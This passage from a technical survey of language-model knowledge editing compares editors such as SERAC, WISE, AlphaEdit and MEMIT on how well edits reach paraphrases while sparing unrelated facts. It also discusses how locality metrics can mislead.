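GRACE transfers badly to newer models. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it on LLaMA-2-7B. It left every unrelated answer unchanged, but its generalization on zsRE was 36% after one edit and 8% after 1,000. Each conflict between nearby edits shrinks their radii, which eventually become too small to contain paraphrases.

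*SAKE*, by Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), applies an edit to any prompt within a distance ε of the centre of a set of examples. The examples are about 100 paraphrases of the edit, and sometimes its consequences too, written by GPT-4 or a person. When Scialanga and colleagues increased ε on 150 CounterFact edits, generalization rose and locality fell, as in the table above. They settled on 6.75 for CounterFact but used 5.5 and 5.3 for the two models they tested on RippleEdits. The smaller values may reflect the RippleEdits test questions, which are about other facts concerning the same subject and so are likely to be closer to the edit.

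Generalization also depends on what happens after an input passes the scope test. SAKE fits a linear map to turn vectors typical of the old fact into vectors typical of the new one, and applies it to the model's last internal vector. When Scialanga and colleagues kept the scope test but added a fixed vector instead of applying the map, generalization on Llama 2 7B fell from 82.0% to 40.7%.

With a distance test, a question about the tower's height can still trigger an edit about its city. On RippleEdits questions about other relations of the edited subject, SAKE scored 56.9% with Llama 2 7B, much better than ROME's 29.9%. This is still a large loss for an editor that could in principle distinguish these questions from those about the edited fact.

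### Better separation between paraphrases and neighbours

Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, measured how much paraphrases of an edited prompt overlap with out-of-scope prompts in models' internal vectors. One of their edits changes the answer to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" shares nearly all its words but is out of scope, while "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" is a paraphrase with a different word order. The Portsmouth prompt's vector is often closer to the edited prompt's than the paraphrase's is.

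They then trained a small network, called a projector, to map the vectors into a new space. The training pulled each edit towards its paraphrases and pushed it at least a fixed distance away from out-of-scope prompts. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which an out-of-scope prompt was closer to the edit than a paraphrase.

| Model | Original vectors | After the projector |
|---|---|---|
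| T5-small | 46 | 6.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | 2.8 |
| Llama-2-7b | 11 | 0 |

Rizwan and colleagues built an editor, PENME, on this projector and used it to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7b. PENME got 90.6% of paraphrases right and preserved 86.9% of out-of-scope answers. On the same two measures, GRACE scored 0.2% and 99.7%, and SERAC scored 65.1% and 37.2%. Raising PENME's threshold still improved generalization and reduced locality, but PENME balanced the two much better than GRACE or SERAC.

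These scores fall short of 100% even though no test pair was in the wrong order for Llama. Even when an edit's own paraphrases and neighbours are perfectly separated, a neighbour can fall inside the radius of a different edit. PENME also needs examples to train its projector, which for the main results were paraphrases and out-of-scope prompts for the edits themselves. With a projector trained on 2,000 other edits, the paraphrase score fell to 81.8% and locality stayed at 87.1%.

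SERAC had already provided similar evidence in 2022. Mitchell and colleagues replaced the classifier that compares two separate vectors with a cross-attention version that processes both texts together. Edit success on QA-hard rose from 0.921 to 0.983, and drawdown fell from 0.029 to 0.009. In fact-checking, success rose from 0.792 to 0.831, and drawdown fell from 0.247 to 0.074. Using a larger network for the classifier made much less difference.

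In the fact-checking edits, one sentence might put the number of coronavirus deaths in the United States at 105,000 and another at 111,000. A single vector for each sentence easily loses that difference, but a cross-attention classifier reads both sentences together and can compare the numbers directly. It takes more computation, though, because it has to process every stored edit with every new input.

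### WISE and the "impossible triangle"

Wang and colleagues compared editors over long sequences of edits and found that none did well on reliability, generalization and locality together. They call this an "impossible triangle". Editors that change the weights damaged unrelated facts, and editors that retrieve stored vectors failed to generalize.

WISE, their alternative, copies the weight matrix of one MLP layer and writes all the edits into the copy. For each new input with key k, it computes

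$$\Delta(x) = \lVert (W' - W)\,k \rVert$$

where W is the original matrix and W′ the edited copy. This is the size of the change that the edits would make to the layer's output for that input. In an ordinary weight edit, every input with a similar key receives some of this change. WISE applies the change in full if Δ exceeds a threshold and otherwise uses the original matrix, so small amounts of leakage disappear. The threshold is the smallest Δ recorded for any edited prompt. An extra training penalty, the routing loss, pushes Δ above 20 for edited prompts and below 5 for unrelated ones.

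After 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, the percentages were:

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning with a penalty against forgetting | 76 | 69 | 8 |
| MEMIT, all edits in one batch | 69 | 65 | 62 |
| GRACE | 93 | 8 | 100 |
| WISE without the routing loss | 84 | 79 | 72 |
| WISE | 77 | 72 | 100 |

The routing loss raised locality by 28 points but lowered reliability and generalization by 7 points each. With 3,000 edits spread over several copies of the layer, the three scores averaged 0.73. They would have averaged 0.82 if WISE had always chosen the right copy, so routing errors were again a large part of the shortfall.

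The triangle describes how existing editors performed and doesn't prove that all three goals conflict. After a single edit, MEND scored at least 93% on all three. WISE's reliability fell from 98% to 77% as the number of edits grew to 1,000, so it reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The perfect locality score is also less impressive than it looks, because the unrelated questions came from a general collection of search queries, such as who wins the Golden Boot in a tie, and are far from any edit. The test included no questions about closely related subjects, as the Louvre was in the earlier example.

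### A different radius for each edit

Some edits should apply to more inputs than others, so *BalancEdit* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate radius for each edit. The paper gives the example of a model that answers questions about pictures. An edit to one cat's name should affect only pictures of that cat, while an edit to the name of a breed should affect pictures of every cat of that breed.

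It does so with two test inputs. The positive sample keeps the picture and rewords the question, so it should be in scope. The negative sample replaces the picture with a plain black image, so it should be out of scope. The radius lies between their distances from the edit:

$$\varepsilon = \alpha\, d(\text{positive}) + (1 - \alpha)\, d(\text{negative})$$

The formula printed in the paper has the two weights the other way round, but the experiments and the discussion of them fit this version. On MiniGPT-4, α had a large effect:

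| α | New pictures answered with the edit (%) | Unrelated answers preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2 | 16.3 |
| 0.2 | 76.5 | 53.1 |
| 1 | 24.2 | 100 |

Guo and colleagues also tried another distance measure and editing the layer below. Each change raised either generalization or locality and lowered the other in every comparison. The choice of negative sample mattered more. Black images gave better generalization and locality than randomly chosen unrelated inputs on MiniGPT-4, but better generalization and slightly worse locality on BLIP-2. A black image is still a crude substitute for a picture of a similar object, and BalancEdit preserved only 53% to 61% of unrelated answers on the harder of its two benchmarks.

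ScopeEdit, from *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (July 2026), also has a gate, but it works at a different time. ScopeEdit changes the weights and computes the gate once, when it writes the edit. One part of each update records the correction itself. Another part is meant to carry it over to other pictures and wordings, and ScopeEdit multiplies that part by

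$$\gamma = \sigma\big(b(\cos - \tau)\big) \cdot \frac{\text{shorter length}}{\text{longer length}}$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the key for the picture and the key for the text, and the fraction compares the lengths of those keys. The function σ maps its input to a number between 0 and 1, τ is a threshold, and b sets how sharply the gate opens around τ. If the picture and the text point to the same thing, γ is large and the edit spreads further. ScopeEdit never compares a later question with the edit, so answering takes no longer as edits accumulate, but the gate also can't block a particular question about the Louvre.

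The table gives scores after 100 edits to LLaVA-v1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. M-ORE is a similar weight editor without the gate, and LiveEdit chooses among stored edits for each input.

| Editor | Reworded questions | Changed pictures | Unrelated text | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 85.0 | 67.1 | 92.3 | 20.8 |
| LiveEdit | 91.4 | 81.5 | 98.1 | 95.3 |
| M-ORE | 90.2 | 80.8 | 96.1 | 90.0 |
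| ScopeEdit | 96.1 | 84.2 | 98.7 | 91.4 |

ScopeEdit beat M-ORE on all four scores, so a weight editor can also improve generalization and locality together. LiveEdit, which checks each input, still did best on unrelated pictures. Guo and colleagues describe the out-of-scope inputs in this benchmark as random and easy, so the comparison doesn't show how either editor would handle inputs that are close to the edit but outside its scope.

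### More edits, more chances for a false match

SERAC's memory uses only about 3 kilobytes per edit, but Mitchell and colleagues note that it "may grow without bound". Accuracy is a more serious concern than storage. Suppose an out-of-scope question has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching any given stored edit, and these chances are independent. With ten edits, 99% of such questions would avoid a false match, but with 1,000 edits only 37% would. Real questions resemble only a few edits, so the decline should be slower. With BalancEdit, locality fell from 54% to 46% when 50 edits shared one memory, while generalization stayed the same. GRACE avoids such collisions by shrinking its radii, but this reduces generalization.

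Checking the memory also takes time. GRACE made a small T5 model 1.32 times slower, although the delay didn't grow over 5,000 edits. Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically training a copy of the model to imitate the whole system, then emptying the memory. That would put the edits back into the weights, where they could again spread to similar inputs.

### Consequences that don't resemble the edit

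The question "Which famous iron tower stands in Rome?" follows from the Eiffel Tower edit but doesn't name the tower. Suppose that, in the earlier example with bell curves, such questions lie at an average distance of 7 from the edit, while the neighbours average 6. A threshold of 5 would accept only 2% of these questions. A threshold of 7 would accept half of them but reject only 16% of the neighbours. Distance is a misleading guide to scope for these questions, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

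These editors' developers report the same weakness. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that after an edit to the latest pandemic in the United States, GRACE won't update the second-to-last one. Guo and colleagues consider an edit that makes Elon Musk the chief executive of X, and doubt that BalancEdit could then name the social app run by the head of SpaceX. SAKE doesn't handle reversed relations like the one in the iron tower question.

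SERAC can learn some of these links if its training includes them, since its classifier doesn't have to rely on shared words. But it retrieves only one edit per question. If one edit moves the tower to Rome and another gives Rome a new mayor, answering a question about the mayor of the tower's city requires both edits. The counterfactual model must also contain the facts needed to apply an edit, such as that Rome is in Italy if the question is which country the tower is now in. SERAC's counterfactual model was much smaller than the model being edited.

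When the scope test misses an in-scope input, the user gets the old fact, because the original model still places the Eiffel Tower in Paris. The same can happen when the model mentions the tower without being asked about it. A request for a weekend itinerary in Paris doesn't mention the tower, so an editor that checks only the request would let the model recommend it. But mistaken edits are easy to undo because the original model is unchanged. Deleting an entry from SERAC's memory removes that edit completely, whereas reversing a weight edit with a second edit can cause further damage.

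## Weight edits designed to reach paraphrases and spare other facts

When an editor changes a model's weights, the weight change itself must determine the edit's scope, because there is no list of edits to check when a question comes in. Researchers have redesigned almost every part of how that change is calculated to get more paraphrases right without disturbing other facts. Some of these designs only trade locality for generalization or the reverse, which a user could also do by adjusting an older editor. If a design improves one without worsening the other, the loss in older editors was avoidable.

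### What λ controls

MEMIT and its successors look for the weight change Δ that minimizes a sum of two errors:

$$\lVert (W + \Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert^2$$

K₁ contains the keys of the edited facts, and V₁ the values the layer should now return for them. K₀ contains keys sampled from ordinary text, which represent everything else the layer stores. The first term is the editing error, and the second measures how much the edit disturbs the sampled facts. λ sets how heavily the second term counts. When λ is very small, the layer returns the new values almost exactly, as ROME requires for its one edit, and when λ is very large, the weights hardly change.

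Raising λ shrinks every input's share of a single edit by the same proportion, so λ alone only moves an editor along the tradeoff. It also affects some edits more than others. MEMIT writes only a fraction q/(1+q) of the change it plans, where q depends on the edited key, and doubling λ halves q. Doubling λ therefore cuts the fraction written from 90% to 82% for an edit that starts with q = 9, but from 50% to 33% for one that starts with q = 1. In their work on MetaKE, Liu and colleagues calculated q for 500 edit requests. The 95th percentile was four to five times the 5th on CounterFact and 49 times on zsRE, so a single λ is unlikely to suit every edit in a benchmark.

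MetaKE deals with this by simulating the weight update while it is still searching for the new value. If the constraints would block much of the planned change, the search adjusts the value. Its loss also penalizes changed outputs on unrelated prompts. In a test of 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, this feedback raised generalization from 88.4% to 92.5% without reducing locality (accuracy on unrelated questions went from 32.7% to 33.1%). When Liu and colleagues ran the simulation but kept its result from influencing the search, the gain disappeared.

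### Writing only in unused directions

AlphaEdit, from Fang and colleagues, replaces the penalty on old facts with a near-prohibition. It first finds the directions that the sampled keys in K₀ hardly use and builds a projection matrix P from them. For any key k, the vector Pk is the part of k that lies in those directions. The editor then applies ΔP to the weights instead of Δ. Since PK₀ is close to zero, the layer's outputs for the sampled keys stay nearly the same, however large Δ is. The remaining objective is

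$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2$$

where K_p contains the keys of earlier edits. The second term keeps the update small, and the third protects what the editor wrote before. The old facts no longer need a λ, but the editor now needs a threshold for how little use makes a direction count as unused. A stricter threshold protects more old facts and leaves fewer directions to write in.

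A paraphrase can lose out because the projection removes part of its key as well. For the first edit, the formula for the update implies that another input receives the following share of the change at the edited key:

$$\frac{(Pk_1)\cdot(Pk)}{\lVert Pk_1 \rVert^2}$$

Only the parts of the two keys that lie in unused directions matter. In this example, keys have three components, and the old facts use only the first. The table compares the shares with those from an update that has no projection or covariance term.

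| Input | Key | Share without projection | Share with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| edited input | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| neighbouring subject | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| first paraphrase | (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| second paraphrase | (0.5, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.76 | 1 |

The projection protects the neighbour completely. It also helps the second paraphrase, whose second component equals the edited key's. But the first paraphrase resembles the edited key mostly in the protected direction, so it loses almost half its share of the edit and may still produce "Paris". The edit would not affect a paraphrase whose key lay entirely in protected directions.

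Eskandar and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT and their own editor, LOKI, on zsRE with Llama 3 8B. Each cell lists generalization first, then locality on unrelated questions.

| Editor | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 97 / 98 | 67 / 73 | 3 / 1 |
| AlphaEdit | 88 / 99 | 84 / 98 | 84 / 94 |
| LOKI | 98 / 99 | 87 / 98 | 86 / 96 |

After one edit, AlphaEdit was 9 points worse than MEMIT on paraphrases and 1 point better on locality, which fits the formula's prediction. On Mistral-7B, it was only 1 point worse on paraphrases. From ten edits on, AlphaEdit was better on both measures in Llama, because MEMIT's successive edits were already damaging the model. Some of that advantage may come from the term that protects earlier edits rather than from the projection.

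LOKI tests the projection more directly. It finds unused directions from the weight matrix rather than from sampled keys, avoiding preprocessing that took about 56 hours on one A100 processor for this model. In Llama 3 8B, a key has 14,336 components and the layer's output has 4,096, so at least 10,240 directions must have no effect on the output. LOKI also picks different layers for each edit and trains them by gradient descent, keeping only the part of each step that lies in the unused directions.

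Eskandar and colleagues compared LOKI with and without the projection in four configurations, keeping all other settings the same and making 1,000 edits in each. The projection raised locality by 39 to 65 points and changed generalization by between −2 and +8 points. With LOKI's choice of layers and no extra loss term, for example, generalization rose from 79% to 87% and locality from 41% to 87%. If the projection had only traded generalization for locality, such large gains in locality would have lowered generalization much more.

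The theory behind LOKI is weaker than this result. Eskandar and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the weight matrix maps to zero every direction that the training keys left unused. Protecting old facts would require the reverse, that the training keys left unused every direction the matrix maps to zero. Otherwise, old keys may extend into those directions, and an edit there would change their outputs. The measured overlap between the two sets of directions was well above chance but far from complete.

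LOKI's results were also less impressive on Temporal, a test of edits about recent subjects. After 75 edits to GPT-J, LOKI scored 36% on generalization and 81% on locality, compared with 28% and 97% for AlphaEdit. WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate copy of a layer, scored 38% and 99%.

### Restraining attention to the edited subject

Prompts about the Eiffel Tower's city and its height can share a key, so only the new value and the later layers that use it can distinguish the two. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for where later layers go wrong. In their main example, a ROME edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to New York, and the edited model then tends to place the Pyramids there too if the text has just mentioned the tower.

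They first copied internal outputs from the edited GPT-J into the original model, a few layers at a time, to see which ones made its answers worse. The whole edit lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 5.3 percentage points. Copying MLP outputs from around the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.6 points, and copying attention outputs from later layers, which ROME doesn't edit, lowered it by up to 3.7.

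Attention weights determine how much a token draws on each earlier token. Wang and colleagues measured how far each edit shifted the last token's attention weights and correlated this with the probability of wrongly answering with the new object. For shifts towards any token, the correlation was 0.49 on prompts about neighbouring subjects preceded by a statement of the edit, and 0.62 on prompts about other facts of the edited subject. For the largest shift towards the last token of the subject's name, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.53, higher than for shifts towards the other tokens.

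A strong edit could cause both the shift and the error, which would make the two correlate. To test this, Wang and colleagues restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers of the edited model and changed nothing else. The probability of the new object fell by 54% on one test and 90% on the other, so the shift itself causes much of the damage.

Their repair adds a penalty to ROME's search for the new value. The penalty applies to an attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention in a layer) only if the head attends to the subject more strongly than any head in that layer did before the edit. It grows as the head's attention pattern moves away from the original. The arrows show percentages for single edits before and after adding the penalty.

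| Model and editor | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects | Neighbours after the edit statement | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.6 → 96.4 | 80.3 → 80.9 | 30.4 → 49.4 | 11.9 → 27.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 99.5 → 96.9 | 82.2 → 83.2 | 52.2 → 58.5 | 29.4 → 47.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 99.5 → 98.9 | 82.5 → 83.0 | 30.6 → 45.6 | 17.4 → 35.4 |

The penalty lowers paraphrase scores by up to about 3 points and raises scores on the two tests that mention the edited subject by 6 to 19 points. This is a much better tradeoff than ROME's own settings offer. Wang and colleagues varied ROME's learning rate, number of steps and essence-drift penalty, and none of these preserved other facts as well as the attention penalty did at the same level of edit success. Applying the penalty to every head gave worse results on both paraphrases and other facts, which suggests that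 an edit needs some of the shift in attention to work.

The edited models still performed far worse than the unedited ones. Llama 3 preferred the correct answer on 92.7% of the questions about other facts before editing, and on 47.7% after a ROME edit with the penalty.

### Making the edit depend on the relation

*Causal Path Alignment* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the same damage to the search for the new value, which can also produce a value that means "Rome" regardless of what follows the tower's name. In a case study, a ROME edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue raised the influence of her name on the answer from about 0.2 to 0.8 on a probability scale, but did not raise the influence of the words "the mother tongue of".

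Their method splits the search into two phases:

1. It leaves the subject alone and looks for a hidden state at the last token of the relation, here "in", that makes the model answer "Rome". This state is the anchor.
2. It looks for a value at "Tower" that causes the model to produce the anchor when it reaches "in".

The second phase does not directly reward the output "Rome". The new value has to affect the output through the model's processing of the relation, so a prompt about the tower's height should lead to a different state and still get its original answer. The table shows percentages for ROME before and after this change.

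| Model | Edited input | Neighbouring subjects | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 → 98.7 | 75.4 → 76.5 | 45.7 → 72.2 |
| GPT-J | 100 → 99.6 | 79.3 → 82.0 | 52.8 → 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.8 → 96.2 | 82.2 → 84.0 | 70.7 → 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 → 99.5 | 61.3 → 83.4 | 56.9 → 84.5 |

Both kinds of locality improved in all four models, but reliability fell slightly. The drop was larger when Liu and colleagues added the method to MEMIT and AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 7B, where reliability fell from 100% to 93.8% with MEMIT and 92.0% with AlphaEdit.

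This comparison has no paraphrase score, and the results elsewhere in the paper are less favourable. On zsRE with GPT-J, the method lowered generalization from 94.2% with plain ROME to 71.0%, and reliability from 99.9% to 87.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the question format. In a question such as "What is the citizenship of Lionel Messi?", the relation comes before the subject. A model that reads from left to right can't use a new value at "Messi" to change how it processes "citizenship", so the anchor has no natural place.

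The choice of layer for the anchor also involves a tradeoff. When Liu and colleagues moved the anchor through the layers of GPT-J, generalization and the score on other facts about the subject moved in opposite directions. They think an anchor close to the output fits the exact wording of the edit request too closely. Causal Path Alignment therefore loses some generalization in exchange for a large gain in one kind of locality.

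Editing at the relation ("in") instead of the subject ("Tower") tends to affect the location of other things rather than other facts about the tower. When Liu and colleagues kept only the first phase, the score on neighbouring subjects dropped to between 20% and 35%. RETS, an earlier editor that writes at the last relation token, scored 42.7% on neighbouring subjects with Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 82.2% for ROME.

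### An inherited learning rate

Causal Path Alignment still searches for its vectors with a learning rate of 0.5. Ye and colleagues lowered the same setting to 0.01 in MEMIT, and their version beat the more heavily constrained MEMIT-LTI on every measure in single edits to Llama-3.1-8B on EVOKE. They also raised the step limit from 25 to 100 so that the search had time to finish, but changed nothing else in MEMIT.

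One of the five measures was success on the edited input. The other four were how often the new object wrongly replaced the correct answer to questions about the subject's other facts, about neighbouring subjects, about neighbouring subjects when the question followed a statement of the edit, and about facts that follow from the edit.

An artefact is a result that comes from how someone carried out a procedure, not from the thing under study. The learning rate is unrelated to the Eiffel Tower, the scope of the edit or the way the model stores facts. Changing it leaves the objective, the layers and the data the same, and both rates satisfy the edit request. A lower learning rate could not have removed any of the damage if overlapping keys or the wording of the request had made that damage unavoidable.

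The size of the change probably explains this. These editors use the Adam optimizer, which moves each component of a vector by roughly the learning rate at every step. Twenty-five steps at 0.5 can move a component by about 12, while 100 steps at 0.01 can move it by only about 1. A low rate therefore limits the written change, much like a larger λ. A tighter limit would normally weaken the edit, but success on the edited input didn't suffer here, so much of the original change was unnecessary.

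However, the comparison didn't measure performance on paraphrases. Writing a smaller change also makes the change smaller for every paraphrase, and a paraphrase that receives only half of it might produce "Paris" again. The experiment is good evidence that part of MEMIT's lost locality was an artefact, but it doesn't show whether recovering that locality reduces generalization. MEMIT-LTI's constraints might still help, since the comparison didn't test them with the lower rate.

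### Stating the scope in the training data

All these methods estimate an edit's scope from a single request. Another approach is to train on examples of what should and shouldn't change. Govind Gangadhar and Karl Stratos do this with ordinary fine-tuning in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024). They train on generated paraphrases of the edit and on similar facts that should stay the same. For the Eiffel Tower, the training set would contain several ways of saying that it is in Rome, along with statements giving the unchanged locations of other landmarks. They also compute the loss only on the answer, not on the prompt. With these changes, fine-tuning matched or beat specialized editors on a score that combines reliability, generalization and locality.

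Huang and colleagues bring such examples into a locate-then-edit method, joint neighbourhood optimization, through their generated lists of facts that should change and facts that should stay. The editor plans the new values v_i for the edited fact and all the changing facts together, minimizing

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) + \alpha \sum_i (1+d_i)\lVert v_i - Wk_i \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

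The first term is small when each value produces its new answer. The second keeps the changes small, especially for a fact whose key is similar to that of a fact that should stay, as measured by d_i, the highest cosine similarity with any preserved key. In the third term, s_ij is large when two changing facts have similar keys, so the editor avoids making the layer produce very different outputs from nearly the same input. As a final check, the gate rejects an edit if the planned values don't produce the intended answers. AlphaEdit's projection then writes the accepted values.

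The table shows percentages for Llama 3 8B after 839 edits about popular subjects from RippleEdits. Every editor received the same generated lists, so the advantage doesn't come simply from having more facts.

| Question | AlphaEdit | Joint optimization without the gate | Joint optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 99.2 | 98.9 | 96.2 |
| Logical consequences | 60.5 | 66.4 | 72.1 |
| Reasoning over several facts | 43.2 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
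| Other names for the subject | 62.6 | 67.7 | 73.3 |
| Other relations of the subject | 55.7 | 66.5 | 72.4 |
| Other correct answers to the edited question | 41.4 | 57.2 | 63.8 |

Even without the gate, generalization and locality both rose, and reliability hardly changed. The gate rejected 3.7% of the edits, which still count in the scores. Rejected edits can't have updated their consequences, so the further gain from adding the gate must come from less damage to the other edits in the sequence. After 2,000 edits on CounterFact, the full method scored 97.7% on paraphrases and 76.6% on neighbouring subjects, compared with 93.6% and 65.6% for AlphaEdit.

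Huang and colleagues also removed each penalty in turn. Without the second penalty, which protects old facts, the two locality scores fell by 16 and 19 points and the three generalization scores by 1 to 2. Without the third, the generalization scores fell by about 11 points and the locality scores by 4 to 5. If generalization and locality drew on the same limited capacity, removing the second penalty should have raised the generalization scores.

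Some of the apparent generalization may be closer to reliability, though. If the list of changing facts for the Eiffel Tower includes its country, the editor writes "Italy" directly, so a correct answer about the country no longer shows that the model inferred it. Ye and colleagues make this point about data augmentation in general, which turns questions outside the training data into questions inside it. In their audit, Huang and colleagues also found that about one edit in ten had a list with a wrong or conflicting fact.

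Training on synthetic documents defines an edit's scope more loosely. *Believe It or Not* tests a method that trains the model on many generated documents written as if the new fact were true. If the new fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, these might include a travel guide to Rome, a news story about queues at the tower and an engineer's account of its foundations. No one has to list the fact's consequences, because the documents will mention many of them.

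The study found that after training on documents, a model often applied the implanted facts in related contexts and kept to them in its answers when challenged. Prompting and locate-then-edit methods failed to implant facts that deeply. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle even after this training.

A model trained without precautions mentions the implanted fact in reply to unrelated queries, and the usual locality tests could easily miss this. For example, an edited model might correctly place the Louvre in Paris and then add that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and a test that checks only the Louvre's location would record no damage.

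## How metrics and prompt format change the picture

Two researchers can ask the same edited model the same question about the Louvre and disagree about whether the edit was local, because they score the answer differently. Generalization scores depend just as much on how a test presents the question, whether the model writes the answer itself, and how much of the answer counts.

### Three ways to score one question

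Suppose an editor has changed the Eiffel Tower's location in a model to Rome, and a locality test uses the prompt "The Louvre is in". The table gives made-up probabilities for the next word.

| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 70% | 30% |
| central | 10% | 35% |
| France | 10% | 15% |
| Rome | 1% | 10% |
| all others together | 9% | 10% |

Three common scoring methods give different verdicts on this edit:

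- Match with a reference answer. The dataset lists "Paris" as correct, but the most probable word is now "central", so the model fails. It might have gone on to write "central Paris".
- Preference for the old object over the new one. "Paris" is still more probable than "Rome", so the model passes, even though the probability of "Rome" has risen tenfold.
- Change in the output distribution. The KL divergence between the two columns is about 0.39, where 0 would mean no change.

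Researchers usually score zsRE by matching reference answers and CounterFact by preference. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, object that neither method accounts for what the model would have answered before the edit.

### Facts the model never knew

To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues tested an unedited Llama 3 8B on 2,000 locality questions from each dataset. GPT-5-nano judged whether each answer agreed with the reference. The last two columns give the percentage of questions on which the model produced the exact reference answer, and its score under the dataset's usual method.

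| Dataset | Model's own answer | Share of questions | Exact match | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | agrees with the reference | 33 | 0.5 | 40.6 |
| zsRE | disagrees | 67 | 0.0 | 37.6 |
| CounterFact | agrees with the reference | 51 | 35.7 | 97.6 |
| CounterFact | disagrees | 49 | 0.0 | 81.2 |

Only a third of the zsRE questions were about facts the model had already learned. It still scored 37.6% on the rest because the usual zsRE method uses teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier words of the answer and checks whether the model predicts the next one. Given "Massachusetts", a model may well predict "Institute of Technology" no matter whose employer the question is about.

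The scores for known and unknown facts therefore differ by only three points on zsRE. If a forgotten fact scores like one the model never knew, an edit that erased every known fact in the sample would lower the overall score from 38.6% to 37.6%. On CounterFact, the score would fall from about 90% to 81%.

### Scores that barely follow the locality penalty

Liu and colleagues then weakened MEMIT's protection of old facts and checked which scores fell. They made 2,000 edits in one batch at each of five values of λ, which sets the strength of that protection and is usually 15,000. Besides the standard scores, they measured the KL divergence and the overlap between the k most probable next words before and after the edit:

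$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap} = \frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{k}$$

S_k and S′_k are the two sets of words. In the Louvre example, the top-1 overlap is 0%, but the top-3 overlap is 100%, because the top three words are the same in a different order. A larger k makes the test ignore such reorderings. Both measures use the prediction at the end of the question, before the answer begins, so they need neither a reference answer nor teacher forcing.

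The table shows percentages for Llama 3 8B.

| λ | CounterFact: preference | CounterFact: top-1 overlap | zsRE: teacher-forced match | zsRE: top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

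The preference score moved by less than three points across a ten-thousandfold change in λ, while top-1 overlap fell by 21. Liu and colleagues ranked the six models by how much the edits disturbed the layer outputs that the penalty protects. They then compared each measure's ranking with this one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. KL divergence and top-k overlap both reached 1.00 on both datasets. Preference scoring reached 0.87 on CounterFact, and teacher-forced matching 0.60 on zsRE.

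The 0.60 is less reassuring than it looks because the paper ignores the sign of each correlation. On zsRE, the score mostly rises as protection weakens, when it should fall. An edited model with hardly any protection scored higher on this measure of locality than the unedited model.

Preference scoring did better on two other models. On CounterFact, its τ was 0.97 for GPT-2 XL and 1.00 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the score for Qwen fell from 85.8% to 68.5%. The main problem with preference scoring on Llama is therefore that the score hardly changes, not that it ranks the edits wrongly. Teacher-forced matching on zsRE did badly on both models, with τ values of 0.07 and 0.20. Top-k overlap kept a τ of 1.00 for every model and dataset, while the τ for KL divergence fell to 0.73 for Qwen on zsRE.

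The comparison favoured the new measures because they and the penalty both concern change from the original model. A change in the next word also isn't always damage. Llama gave the exact reference answer to 0.2% of zsRE questions before editing and 5.2% after ordinary MEMIT edits. The edits probably taught it to start its answers with just a name instead of a full sentence. That would raise the match with reference answers and lower top-1 overlap even if the model lost no facts. An overlap of 43.6% is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but it doesn't mean the model lost more than half its facts.

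The choice of measure can still decide whether a tradeoff appears at all. These are zsRE results for Llama 3 8B from a comparison of ten editors:

| Editor | Generalization | Teacher-forced match | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.6 | 38.6 | 100 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.9 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| MEMIT | 88.4 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| PMET | 90.6 | 47.8 | 13.1 |

PMET scores higher than MEMIT on both generalization and locality under the standard metrics, but when measured by top-1 overlap, it is only two points higher on generalization and 33 points lower on locality.

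Liu and colleagues also checked whether the ten editors ranked in the same order on both datasets. For Llama, the average τ was 0.10 with the standard locality scores and 0.82 with the distribution-based ones. The gap was similar for GPT-2 XL (0.11 and 0.62) and Qwen (−0.18 and 0.72). Part of the instability must arise because preference on CounterFact and teacher-forced matching on zsRE are different measures.

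### When the model writes its own answer

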